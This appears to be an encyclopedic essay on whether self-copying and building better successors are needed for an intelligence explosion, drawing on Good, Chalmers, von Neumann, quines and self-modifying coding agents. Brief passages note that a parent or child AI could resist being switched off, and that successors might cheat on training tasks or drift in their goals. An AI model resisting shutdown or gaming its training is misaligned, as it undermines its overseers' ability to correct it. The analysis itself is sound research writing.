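# Self-copying and self-improvement in the intelligence explosion argument

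## Copying oneself, changing oneself and building a successor

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, so such a machine could design a better one. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The term now covers any rapid rise in machine capability in which each system helps build a better one.

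Good's passage does not mention copying as part of such a chain. Later literature discusses it, sometimes as a separate ability and sometimes as a kind of improvement. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI*, which classifies the ways an AI could improve itself, lists a change in the number of AIs alongside hardware and code rewriting. Ten identical machines are not obviously a better machine, so four terms are needed to distinguish the possibilities.

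### Four terms

Self-copying is an agent's ability to produce another working instance of itself. A strawberry plant does it by sending out a runner that takes root and becomes a second plant with the same genes. In his newsletter *Import AI*, Jack Clark described a prototype computer virus that comes close to self-copying by an AI system. The virus uses AI models to break into computers and then runs those models on the victims' hardware.

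Copyability is a weaker property. A system is copyable if someone can duplicate it, whether or not it can duplicate itself. A trained AI model is copyable because it consists of a file of numbers (its weights) and the code that runs them, so anyone with both and enough hardware can start a second instance. If an operator duplicates the weights onto a thousand more servers, the model has not copied itself, and it may not have access to its own weights.

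Forecasts that mention copies may assume only that an AI can be copied. Tom Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collected definitions from more than two dozen texts, including Good's and the forecast *AI 2027*. *AI 2027* describes a "superhuman AI researcher" that does the job of the best human researcher, only faster, and cheaply enough to run lots of copies. An AI company could run those copies. The definition doesn't specify whether the AI would have the skill and access to start one on its own.

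Self-modification is a change that an agent makes to itself, whether or not the change is an improvement. A small example is a person training her memory until she can recite a shuffled deck of cards. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, mentions an AI that develops ways to fine-tune its own weights, adjusting them by further training. Self-Aware Systems (2007), the website of the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, describes an extreme case, a system that has a model of its own program, its hardware and the logic it reasons with, and that can change every aspect of itself.

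A successor is a system that an earlier system builds or helps to build, and that is meant to be more capable. Machinists have long used a lathe to cut the parts for a more accurate lathe. The AI counterpart is a model that improves pretraining, the long first stage of training, for the next model.

Good distinguished self-modification from building a successor. Right after the passage on the explosion, he described a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He did not consider this a great obstacle, since the machine could gradually improve itself by acquiring new equipment. He had made the same argument in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where people teach a machine how it is built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He wrote that a selfish machine might not wish to replace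 itself, but its owners could let it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. Becoming larger comes close to copying if the machine adds more of what it already has. Good partly recognized this in the same essay, where he remarked that if several machines communicated closely enough, whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition.

The distinction between changing oneself and building a successor is also blurry. The "tiling agents" problem concerns when an agent would choose to modify another agent, its successor, and which properties would survive the change. In *Seeking collaborators*, a project description on this problem, predecessor and successor are usually the same agent at different times. If an AI writes an improved version of its own files, starts it and shuts down the old version, one could say either that it modified itself or that it built a successor.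 Both differ from exact copying, because the AI running at the end is different from the original.

### Two senses of recursive self-improvement

Much of the debate goes on under the name of recursive self-improvement, often shortened to RSI, and people use the name for different things.

In the narrow sense, recursive self-improvement means that one system rewrites the algorithm it runs on, and so becomes better at further rewriting. This sense comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post from his debate with the economist Robin Hanson. In his example, someone asks an AI to write a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories. This would be an ordinary programming task, except that the AI uses X for its own memory. Once it has found a better algorithm, it can put that algorithm into its own code and bring a better memory to its next task,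 which may be improving another of its algorithms. The AI is thus redesigning itself, whereas human inventions have not changed the design of the human brain, which came from natural selection.

Yudkowsky defended a narrow definition of recursive self-improvement against people who kept telling him that humanity was already improving itself recursively. He answered that inventing agriculture and using it to support more inventors differs from "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM", and that people must acknowledge this difference before they can argue about whether the two processes behave alike.

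Hanson was not persuaded. He took recursion to mean that one kind of growth makes other kinds easier, a pattern already common in standard growth theory, and he asked Yudkowsky for a precise alternative. Yudkowsky defined it as a new feedback loop from the final output of a chain of design work back to the design of something near the start of the chain. Instead of evolution making minds, there are minds making minds. Hanson replied that better transport had created new feedback loops too. Yudkowsky's formula is also broader than the sense he had been defending, a weakness neither man raised, because "minds making minds" fits a machine that builds a separate successor and never changes its own code.

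The broad sense of recursive self-improvement covers all of this, because it means any process in which AI helps to produce more capable AI. Ord counts both an AI that improves its own files and one that builds an entirely new system. He also counts cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out, so recursive self-improvement in this sense can happen without any explosion. Everyday usage in 2026 is close to this. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), for example, explains RSI on his weblog as "when AI systems help train their successors".

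Simon Lermen argues in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that OpenAI's announced goal looks more like AI-automated AI research than recursive self-improvement. The systems would curate data, tune parameters and improve training environments, much as human researchers do, with no special insight into their own workings. Such a system might detect that its working memory is too small but have no method for enlarging it.

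Lermen thinks the difference matters for speed, because a system that understands and edits itself gets feedback quickly, while research on opaque networks is slower and can go wrong between generations. New models might, for instance, learn to cheat on training tasks that their less capable predecessors designed. He also thinks it matters for goals. A system that understands how its own preferences work may be able to carry them over intact, whereas one that trains a successor has the same difficulty as human developers in giving an AI the goals they intend, and the goals could drift over several generations.

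Lermen's point about words is fair, but his forecast about speed is shakier. A commenter on the forum version of his essay pointed out that compute, human research and experiments drive current progress, and that looking inside models and modifying them directly has so far brought poor returns. The commenter asked why this should change. Lermen also expects automated research to speed up AI development substantially, so the dispute is about how much faster the narrow kind would be.

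A post on the forum LessWrong, *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?*, draws nearly the same distinction and calls the two versions "easy" and "hard". In the easy version, AIs take over from human AI researchers and develop other, better AIs, for example if GPT-5 trained GPT-6 from scratch. In the hard version, an AI changes its own architecture and becomes more efficient while keeping exactly the same memories and goals. Adjusting numerical weights does not count. The poster suspects that neural networks may be incapable of the hard version, and adds that it would carry no danger of misalignment because the AI creates no successor. That is true only because the definition requires the goals to stay the same, and a real system that attempted the change could fail to preserve them.

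Commenters question the distinction between improving oneself and building a successor. One sees a continuum and cites the view that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is already an early, partial case of self-improvement because it writes most of the code used to improve it. Another does not understand how creating a new version of oneself differs from creating a successor. The poster answers that a new version keeps the original's memories and goals. If only some of them carry over, the distinction becomes one of degree.

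People also disagree about how strong the feedback has to be, which is a separate question from whether a system changes itself or builds a successor. Researchers at METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that some writers use "RSI" whenever better models help to improve models at all, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to produce super-exponential growth, or for fully autonomous development. They decided to avoid it as a technical term. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses one of the more demanding definitions. It requires an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and it adds "We are not there yet". Lermen's complaint still applies to this definition, because it requires a successor rather than a system that rewrites itself.

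### Three separate questions

Self-copying and successor building raise three questions that are easy to run together:

1. Does having one of these abilities imply having the other?
2. Does an intelligence explosion need self-copying, successor building or both?
3. Do the two abilities come apart in the AI systems that people actually build?

The ability to copy oneself and the ability to help build a better successor are logically separable, meaning that neither implies the other. One ability implies another only if no possible agent could have the first without the second, so a single coherent counterexample, even an imaginary one, refutes the claim. A strawberry plant can copy itself but cannot design a better strawberry plant. Conversely, imagine a model behind a locked interface that cannot read or move its own weights but can write the training code for a stronger model, which engineers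 then train. This model helps to build successors but cannot copy itself.

An agent that can build a better machine can perhaps also build one just as good as itself, but an equally good machine is not a copy. A chess coach may train pupils to match or surpass her own strength, yet have no way to produce a second coach with her memories and habits.

None of this settles which of these abilities an intelligence explosion needs, just as the relationship between reading and writing doesn't settle which of them a job requires; that depends on the job. The two are logically separable, and some stroke patients can still write but cannot read what they have written, though most people who have learned one have also learned the other.

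An explosion might likewise require both abilities. Much depends on AI labour, the total research work that AI systems supply. This varies with how many systems are running, how fast they run and how well each one works. If a single machine supplied too little labour to design the next one in reasonable time, the chain would need copies, but an operator could make them, so the machine would not have to copy itself.

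Economists have found that copying and improving can have very different effects. Cunningham quotes Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, who reviewed models of economic growth under advanced AI in 2023. They say that fully automating production, so that machines can self-replicate, would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research, so that machines can self-improve, would accelerate the change but might not cause it alone. They were writing about the output of a whole economy, where replication means machines making more machines, so the result may not apply to research inside an AI company. But it does make it harder to assume that self-improvement must matter more than self-copying.

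An AI with enough access to train a successor on a company's computers might well be able to copy its own weights there too, but the company could also block one and allow the other. Which of these happens in practice is an empirical question.

### Exponential, super-exponential and singular growth

"Explosion" is a loose word, and authors who use it have different curves in mind.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period. At 10% a month, 100 becomes 110, 121, 133 and 146. Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential. Ord gives the example of monthly growth rates that climb from 10% to 20% to 30%. If the rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, 100 becomes 110, 132, 172 and 240, and reaches about 31,000 after a year, compared with 314 at a steady 10%. The rate must keep rising without limit, because if it levelled off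 at 50%, steady growth of 60% a month would eventually overtake it.

Singular growth is more extreme. In the mathematical model, the quantity passes every finite level before a certain date. This would happen if each doubling took half as long as the one before, because infinitely many doublings would then fit into a finite time. Ord's climbing percentages do not produce singular growth, since they give an enormous but finite figure for every future month.

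The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made much the same distinction in 2019. In their "Type I" explosion, growth rates rise without bound but stay finite at every moment, while in "Type II", output becomes infinite in finite time. Other work blurs the difference because, in the equation that modellers of AI progress commonly use, every super-exponential curve is also singular. Ord traces the difference to the generation time, which is the time between one system and the working successor it helped to build. He argues that unless this time shrinks towards zero fast enough, growth can be super-exponential but not singular.

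No serious author expects machine intelligence, or the economy, to become infinite on the predicted date, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this will happen. They expect the model to stop matching reality before then. David Roodman, who fitted a curve of this kind to the history of world output in 2020, wrote of the explosion it projects, "It wouldn't reach infinity, but it could be big." Some measures can harmlessly become infinite. A machine that never makes a mistake on a certain kind of task has an infinite average time between failures, which only means that it gets the answer right 100% of the time.

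## The argument step by step, and where copying could enter

### Good's argument in six steps

Good put his argument in a few sentences and left several steps for the reader to supply. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, had already given a shorter version, in which people set a good enough machine to designing an even better one and an "explosion" follows. In full, the argument runs like this:

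1. People build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine can design one better than itself.
4. That machine can do the same, and so can each machine after it.
5. The gains do not fade too fast from one machine to the next.
6. The steps do not take longer and longer.

The 1965 passage contains the first three steps. It only implies the repetition in step 4, as *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* observes. Steps 5 and 6 come from the word "explosion". If the gains shrank quickly, or if each machine took ten times as long to design as the last, machines would still improve, but not explosively.

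Step 3 does not quite follow from steps 1 and 2, because a machine that designs better than people do might still be unable to design anything better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), supplies the missing step by noting that people designed the first machine. If that machine is a better designer than people are, he reasons, it can design something more intelligent than the best machine people can design, and therefore more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the second machine, with the first machine in the place of people.

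None of the six steps mentions copying. The people who build the first machine do not copy themselves. Good expected this machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, so it would somewhat resemble a brain, but it would still be a new kind of thing. Ultraintelligent machines would design the later machines, and Good declined to guess "what principles they will devise", so he was evidently not picturing a series of duplicates. He also wrote of machines designing other machines, which is less demanding than building them. People could build what the machine had designed.

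Some later wordings sound closer to copying. Yudkowsky restates Good's thesis as the claim that a machine could build "a smarter version of itself", which suggests an edited copy. Good wrote only of better machines. But the issue Yudkowsky emphasizes, how much extra intelligence a system gains by reinvesting its mental work in better minds, concerns step 5.

### Chalmers's extendible method

Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into an argument with three premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each holds only "absent defeaters", meaning that no disaster, reluctance or deliberate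 prevention stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others.

The difference between copying and improving matters for the move from AI to AI+. Chalmers argues that people will create AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems. He argues that they will soon be able to extend the method, and that doing so will produce AI+. He thinks direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are likely to be extendible. If people can produce an AI with a learning algorithm, for example, they can probably improve the algorithm or extend the learning process.

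Biological reproduction is his example of a method that is not obviously extendible. It is the standard way of making human-level intelligence and works very reliably, but if people have better sex, "it does not follow that our babies will be geniuses". He allows that genetic engineering might change this.

One could object that reproduction has already led to higher intelligence, since our distant ancestors were less intelligent than we are. Chalmers replies in a footnote that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, through reproduction, variation and natural selection, but that he means "creation" in a more direct sense. His answer seems right, because reproduction without variation and selection would have produced the same animal over and over.

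A closer parallel to copying an AI is brain emulation, simulating a brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour. Chalmers notes that beyond a certain point, better emulation does not produce a more intelligent system. A perfect emulation of a mediocre chess player, for example, plays mediocre chess. He adds that emulated brains running on faster hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ much sooner than people could without them. In that case the emulations would speed up the search for an extendible method, and the gains in intelligence would then come from that method.

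The same contrast applies to present AI models. Copying a trained model duplicates the product of a training method without improving the method itself. Training the next model on the current one's output does not automatically improve anything either. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) points out that if a successor learns only to reproduce its predecessor's distribution of outputs, perfect training yields that same distribution. To improve on the predecessor, the training needs some criterion for what counts as better.

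To get from AI+ to AI++, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also gives a version that avoids the word "intelligence". Let G(x) measure some ability of a system x, such as programming, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G in any system that x can create. For growth to continue, the first system's G′ must be greater than its G, and whenever one system in the chain has a higher G than another, its G′ must be higher by at least the same ratio.

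Suppose that people score 100 and can create a machine that scores 110. The machine's G is 1.1 times theirs, so its G′ is at least 1.1 × 110, or 121. If this continues, a hundredfold rise takes at most 49 generations. Now suppose that a system can copy itself perfectly but can create nothing better. Its G′ equals its G, so if it scores 100, every later generation also scores 100.

Chalmers doubts that the proportionality thesis holds for every possible system, and he shows that a weaker premise is enough for the argument. It needs only some property, which he calls φ, such that a system with φ can always produce a more intelligent system with φ. This is a much weaker requirement than copying. Skill at design might be enough, and a system and its successor could differ in code, hardware and all their memories.

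### Four imagined agents

Four hypothetical AI systems differ in whether they can copy themselves and whether they can create better successors. The copier can start another working instance of itself on any computer it can reach, but it cannot design a better system. The builder can create better successors but cannot copy itself. The all-rounder can do both, and the bystander can do neither.

The copier fails at step 3. It also cannot be the machine in step 1, because a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity surpasses them at design too. Hall (2007) argues in *Self-improving AI* that even if people can eventually create an AI equal to themselves, and that AI can create another equal to itself, it does not follow that either people or the AI could improve themselves without limit. Hall also considers chimpanzees, which can reproduce and learn a good deal but will never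 create even a chimp-level AI, however long they work on it.

Copying might, however, turn systems that are not builders individually into a group that is one. This could happen if Hall is right to conclude that human-level AIs would have to reach the level of research scientists, and form a community, before unlimited feedback could begin. The copies would need some relevant skill to pool, since a thousand copies of a chess program could not design a better machine. A group that can design one satisfies step 3, whether the systems copied themselves or an operator copied them.

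The first four steps hold for the builder as long as each of its successors is also a builder. The builder might be an analogue machine whose exact state nobody can read out, including the machine itself. No one could copy it, but it could still design a digital machine that surpassed it, which could then design the next.

The all-rounder passes the same steps for the same reason, and would still pass them if it could not copy itself. The bystander, like the copier, fails at step 3. The outcome depends on building and is the same with or without self-copying, so self-copying is not one of the argument's premises.

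Copying could still affect steps 5 and 6, because these concern amounts. A lone builder might need a century to build each successor, or run out of ideas that it has the resources to test, and copies could help with both problems.

### When the ability to build brings the ability to copy

A machine that could design its own superior could often copy itself too, but not always, even though copying sounds like the easier job. An agent can copy itself if it has a full specification of itself, can build anything for which it has a full specification, and has the materials, which for software means enough spare hardware.

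A system can have a specification without understanding it. For example, a program can copy a file of weights without any information about what the numbers do. An AI model that can access its own weights and code and run programs on other computers therefore comes close to meeting the conditions.

But an agent may lack its own specification. In Good's 1962 essay, people supply it by teaching the machine how it was built. His 1965 passage has no such step and doesn't need one. People have no full specification of the human brain and cannot build one, yet they have designed machines that beat them at arithmetic and chess. Good did think people would have to understand more about the brain, or about human thought, before they could design an ultraintelligent machine, but that is still far less than a complete specification.

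An agent may also lack the computing power to build a model as large as itself. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking a commercial AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model as it could from scratch. It did so after a single prompt with little detail on how to proceed. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried and evaluated many changes, apparently with some success. The AI carried out most of the steps of making another AI, but the new model was far weaker than the one that made it. This did not surprise Conitzer, because scale matters greatly and an ordinary user presumably gets little computing power. Under those conditions, the AI could not have built a model of its own size, even from its own specification.

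Some researchers think an AI does need access to its own description. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) start from the mathematician John von Neumann's conclusion that a self-reproducing machine needs two parts, the machine proper and a tape that holds its description. They propose that lasting, autonomous self-improvement likewise depends on introspection, meaning a system's capacity to simulate its own operations and aim changes at them. They suggest that below some threshold of introspection, improvement may stay partial, depend on outside support or turn into decline. As evidence that current models are below this threshold, they cite methods in which a model criticises and revises its own answers, where the gains level off after a few rounds.

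Their condition concerns a system that is itself "undergoing improvement", so it fits recursive self-improvement in the narrow sense. A builder that designs a separate machine needs a description of that machine, but not of itself. The evidence also has other possible explanations. Zhang and colleagues discuss model collapse, in which models get worse as they train on the output of earlier models, and accept that it would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

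Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, similarly lists conditions an AI must meet before it can start improving itself, including access to its own source code. If these conditions are necessary, an AI that improves itself in the narrow sense already has most of what it needs to copy itself. That is much less true of an AI that only contributes to a successor, for instance by writing training code for its developers.

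### Editing a copy

Copying helps self-improvement most directly when an AI changes a copy of itself and leaves the original alone. Turchin explains that an AI might have to work this way because a program may crash if it alters the part of its code that is currently running. So the AI would probably rewrite a copy of its code and then either restart as the new version or run the new version on another machine. If the new code turned out to be faulty, the AI would need some way to stop the new version and return to the original.

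Engineers can replace parts of a running program without stopping it, as they do in telephone switches, so Turchin overstates the case when he calls it impossible for a program to literally rewrite its own code. The danger he describes is greatest for the core of a program, which is always in use.

Running two versions creates what Turchin calls the "parent and child" problem. The parent has to test whether the child performs better, whether it has bugs and whether it keeps the parent's values. The parent must be able to switch the child off if it fails, and be ready to switch itself off if the child succeeds. Either version could resist being switched off. Testing can also be slow. A chess programmer told Turchin that confirming an improvement of about 1% takes more than 10,000 games between the old and new versions of a program.

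Experimental coding agents already improve by changing copies of themselves. A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to write and repair software, including its own source code. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) describes a system in which selected agents modify their own code to produce new agents. The system adds some of these to an archive and selects later parents from it. The agents cannot change the procedure that selects parents and maintains the archive.

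Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, use copies more as a way to try out changes. Their method, ELITE, proposes several improvements to an agent and implements each one on a separate copy. Simple checks discard the copies that do not run properly. The language model then compares the code of the rest to see which changes would work together, which overlap and which conflict. It writes a compatible set of the changes afresh into the original agent rather than choosing one of the copies. If the result fails a stricter check, the original agent stays in place.

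On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, the agent's score rose from 60.0% to 85.6%. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7%, but it took 8.8 times as long and had to keep trying out its new agents on test tasks, which ELITE never did. Performance collapsed when Ren and colleagues removed the checks on whether the children ran.

These results show that copying and editing can produce better agents. They are weaker evidence about an explosion, because the language model stayed the same and only the software around it changed. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) also cautions that gains over a limited number of generations do not necessarily imply sustained acceleration. The agents also did not need to be able to copy themselves on their own initiative, because the researchers' procedure copied them.

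Starting from a copy also makes step 3 easier. An agent that designs a successor from nothing must first match its own level, while one that starts with a working copy only has to find one change that helps. A cook who could never have invented bread may still discover that a given recipe improves if the dough rises for longer. Access to a copy could therefore let a weak designer build a better successor when it otherwise couldn't.

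The drawback is that small changes can lead to a dead end, a design that every small change makes worse even though a better design exists elsewhere. Chalmers thinks this is less likely than it sounds, because there are so many ways to vary an intelligent system. He adds that designers can also spot a promising kind of design that is very different from the current one and move straight to it. Turchin's list of possible improvements includes one such change, in which an AI codes a new AI from scratch on a completely different design. A builder that cannot copy itself can do this as well as one that can.

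### Doing without copies

Besides providing something to edit, copying can supply more workers, keep a backup and spread an improvement. If the builder can be copied, an operator could do all of this copying for it. A builder that nobody can copy, such as the analogue machine, could still get much of the benefit in other ways.

An AI could get more workers without copying itself. Turchin suggests that it could create simpler AIs for particular jobs, which would be easier for it to control than full copies, or pay people to write or check code. These workers might be worse at research than the original AI, which could slow the chain of improvements.

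The builder could experiment on small models like the one Conitzer's AI trained. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so this is an imperfect substitute for editing a full copy. The builder could also edit its successor, if the successor is digital.

An AI that builds a separate successor has less need of a backup than one that rewrites itself, because a failed successor leaves its builder unharmed. But it cannot guard against its own breakdown before it finishes a successor, which would end the chain unless people or another machine could carry on the work.

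An AI system could spread an improvement without copying itself, by passing on only the improvement. Ren and colleagues' method does something similar when it writes useful changes from several children into one descendant. A better training procedure can likewise be shared with every team that trains models, but a skill that exists only in one system's weights is harder to pass on without copying the weights.

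The analogue builder would need these substitutes only until its first digital successor was running. Unlike its builder, that successor could be copied, so an operator could use copies of it as workers, test subjects and backups.

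## Whether a machine can build something better than itself

### Von Neumann's puzzle

People had doubted Good's third step, in which a machine designs one better than itself, long before he wrote it down. The mathematician John von Neumann took up the problem in the late 1940s, while he was helping to design some of the first electronic computers. He set out an early answer in *The general and logical theory of automata*, a lecture he gave in Pasadena on September 20, 1948, and gave a fuller answer at the University of Illinois in December 1949.

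Von Neumann remarked on two conclusions that contradict each other, although each feels obvious while one is thinking about it. The first is that a line of machines that build machines should get simpler with each generation. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently needs a complete description of it as well as rules for assembling it, so the builder should always be the more complicated of the two. The second is that living things can become more complicated over generations, since today's organisms descend from far simpler ones.

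The pessimistic conclusion has stayed popular. *Theoretical Background*, a chapter of a NASA study on self-replicating machines, calls it "necessary degeneracy" and gives the typical example that an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars will ever build an assembly line.

Von Neumann thought both observations were right, but about machines of different sizes. Below some critical size, machines can only build simpler machines. Above it, the building of machines by machines, "if properly arranged, can become explosive" (quoted by Zhang and colleagues), with each machine producing others more complex than itself. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, if the parts were simple things like girders, switches and artificial muscles, but admitted he had no good estimate.

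"Explosive" here means that complexity could rise from one generation to the next, even if each generation took a thousand years. Good's explosion also requires the gains not to dwindle and the steps not to take longer and longer, and von Neumann's claim doesn't cover either condition.

He also struggled to define what was supposed to increase. He called it "complication" and meant the ability to do difficult things rather than the object's intricacy. But to estimate the critical size, he resorted to counting parts. The two measures can give different results, since a heap of ten million girders has many parts but can't do anything.

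### The constructor, the copier and the controller

Von Neumann imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts. It has three components and a tape. The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine from the tape and builds that machine from the parts. The copier, B, copies a description without interpreting it. The controller, C, runs the other two in turn, attaches the copy to the new machine and releases it.

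Let d(X) stand for a description of some machine X, and let the arrow point to what the machine builds. Then, in a notation close to the one in Taylor, in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability*,

A + B + C + d(X) → X + d(X)

X can be any machine that the available parts allow. If X is the builder itself, the result is self-copying:

A + B + C + d(A + B + C) → A + B + C + d(A + B + C)

An old objection is that this must lead to an infinite regress. The description is part of the machine, so a complete description would have to include a description of the description, and so on. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, explains that von Neumann avoided this by using the tape twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it, so the tape has to describe A, B and C but not itself.

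Von Neumann later worked out a detailed version on a grid of squares, each in one of 29 states. One machine and its tape take up about 200,000 squares, and nobody ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

The design becomes relevant to improvement when the description includes an extra part, D, which has nothing to do with reproduction. Suppose that D is a drill:

A + B + C + d(A + B + C + D) → A + B + C + D + d(A + B + C + D)

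The parent has no drill, but its offspring does, and the offspring can pass the drill on. Suppose an accident changes the tape's description of D to that of a faster drill, D′. The next machine has the faster drill and a tape that describes it, so all its descendants have the faster drill too. An accident to the description of A, B or C would usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. If an accident damages a machine's drill but not its tape, the offspring still gets a normal drill, because the constructor works from the tape.

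### Where the improvement comes from

A believer in necessary degeneracy could object that the parent without a drill already carried a full description of one, so if the tape counts as part of the machine, the offspring is no more complicated than its parent. Von Neumann raised this objection himself. A constructor produces X only when it has a description of X, and on any reasonable measure the description is as complex as X.

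The faster drill is a better example because its description is new. But that description came from an accidental change to the tape, and the machine only built what the tape described. Von Neumann therefore showed that construction does not have to lose anything and that a machine can pass on an improvement, but not that a machine can come up with one.

According to Taylor, von Neumann thought descriptions can keep growing because the copier has a fixed size but can copy a tape of any length. A machine can therefore pass on a description of something much larger than its own copier without first building a larger copier.

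McMullin, in *John von Neumann and the Evolutionary Growth of Complexity*, argues that von Neumann's real problem was how machines can build machines more complex than themselves, "in a general and open-ended way", although most people remember his work as a proof that machines can reproduce. Reproduction alone is too easy to be the problem, because on a grid where a square lights up whenever a neighbouring square is lit, a lit square already reproduces itself. McMullin suggests that a solution would be a class of machines ranging from simple to very complex, with mutations leading from each to others. He adds "for good measure" that every machine in the class should be able to reproduce itself, because Darwinian selection requires it. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes, also says that von Neumann did not set out to demonstrate self-reproduction.

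McMullin's reading fits von Neumann's stated purpose of obtaining machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. It also separates what is sufficient for improvement from what is necessary. Copying with heritable changes, together with selection, is enough for machines to improve blindly, but it doesn't follow that they need copying to improve at all.

Improvement through random changes needs copying because most of the changes do harm. Suppose nine out of ten changes leave a machine unable to reproduce, and each machine has one offspring with one change. The line then has a one in ten billion chance of lasting ten generations. If each machine instead has a thousand offspring, about a hundred of them can reproduce, and a few of those may be better than their parent. A designer can reject many bad changes on paper or after testing them on a small model, so a line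 with only one successor per generation could survive.

Von Neumann's parts are enough to describe such a line. This time, let D be a designer that can write descriptions of new machines. D writes a description of X, a machine that contains a constructor and a better designer. The constructor A builds X, and X's designer then writes a description of something better still. The line never uses the copier, because each machine's designer writes the description of its successor.

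The designer is the weak point in this chain, because von Neumann's theory does not guarantee that D can write a description of a better designer. His work removes one reason for thinking that Good's third step must fail, but whether the step succeeds still depends on the designer's ability.

### Copying without a stored description

A machine may not need a stored description of itself to copy itself. Laing's doctoral dissertation at Binghamton, *Automation self-reference* (1977), presented a theoretical machine that can reproduce despite starting without a description of its own structure. He offered it as a counterexample to a conjecture of von Neumann's.

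*Theoretical Background* describes the method, based on an earlier paper by Laing. The machine has a built-in routine that makes a small, partly independent analyser, which moves over the machine and records the type and position of each component. The machine uses the analyser's report to build a duplicate. This also answers the objection that a part can never comprehend the whole, because the analyser looks at one component at a time and doesn't have to comprehend anything.

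An agent without its own specification might be able to get one by inspecting itself, which would mean that more kinds of builders can also copy themselves. However, inspection only works if every component is accessible and doesn't change while it is being read. Von Neumann preferred to use a description stored on a tape, because a working machine reacts when something probes it and a tape doesn't. A trained AI model avoids this problem because its weights are a file that stays the same while another program copies it.

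A machine that copies itself from a stored description passes on its original design, whereas one that copies itself by inspection also passes on any later changes, including wear and damage. Taylor adds that a tape keeps the instructions for reproduction in one place, so changes elsewhere on it can't interfere with them. A machine that copies itself by inspection may have no part that can safely vary. This is a serious disadvantage for a line of machines that improves by accident, but a designer could avoid it by working out which parts are safe to change.

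### Perfect copying without improvement

Some computer programs print an exact copy of their own code, without reading it from a file, and do nothing else. Programmers call these programs quines, after the philosopher W. V. Quine.

A program can't do this by simply containing its whole text in quotation marks, because the quotation would have to be as long as the program that contains it. It has to use one piece of text twice, as in this instruction to a person with a pencil:

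> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out the same instruction. The words outside the quotation marks are commands and the words inside are the text they act on, like von Neumann's machine and its tape. In *Recursion Theorems and Self-Replication Via Text Register Machine Programs*, Moss writes a program that outputs its own text, using a language with only two symbols and five kinds of instruction.

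A quine does not improve by copying itself, since its thousandth copy is identical to the first. It is also far smaller than von Neumann's estimate of millions of parts, because it is only a line or two of text that relies on a computer to read and run it. The size a self-copier needs to be thus depends heavily on what its surroundings provide. *Theoretical Background* describes an extreme case, a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into a second robot that is otherwise complete.

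Quines are one case of a general result, the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. In Moss's version, take any program p that accepts two inputs. There is then a program q such that, for every input r,

q(r) = p(q, r)

Running q on r gives the same result as running p on the text of q together with r. So if a program can do something with the text of any program it receives, there is another program that does the same thing with its own text.

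If p prints its first input, q is a quine. If p counts the characters in its first input, q prints its own length. If p prints its first input with an extra line, q prints a program one line longer than itself. The theorem covers all three cases, but the longer program in the last one is not necessarily better than q.

If somebody wrote a program p that turned every program into a better one, Kleene's theorem would supply a program that prints a better version of itself. All the difficulty lies in writing p. The theorem shows that a program can easily get access to its own text, but that doesn't help much without some idea of what to change.

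Two of Moss's exercises for students show other possibilities. One asks for an endless series of programs, all different, in which each prints the next. The other asks for two different programs that print each other. Neither copies itself, but each reappears every second generation.

### Improvement without copying

In 1964 the logician John Myhill proved that there is an endless sequence of machines, M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each machine builds the next. Each new machine is better than its parent in that it proves all the same theorems and at least one more.

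One way to construct such a sequence uses Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Under that theorem, a consistent set of axioms that is strong enough for basic arithmetic, and that a computer can list, cannot be used to prove its own consistency. (A set of axioms is consistent if no contradiction follows from it.)

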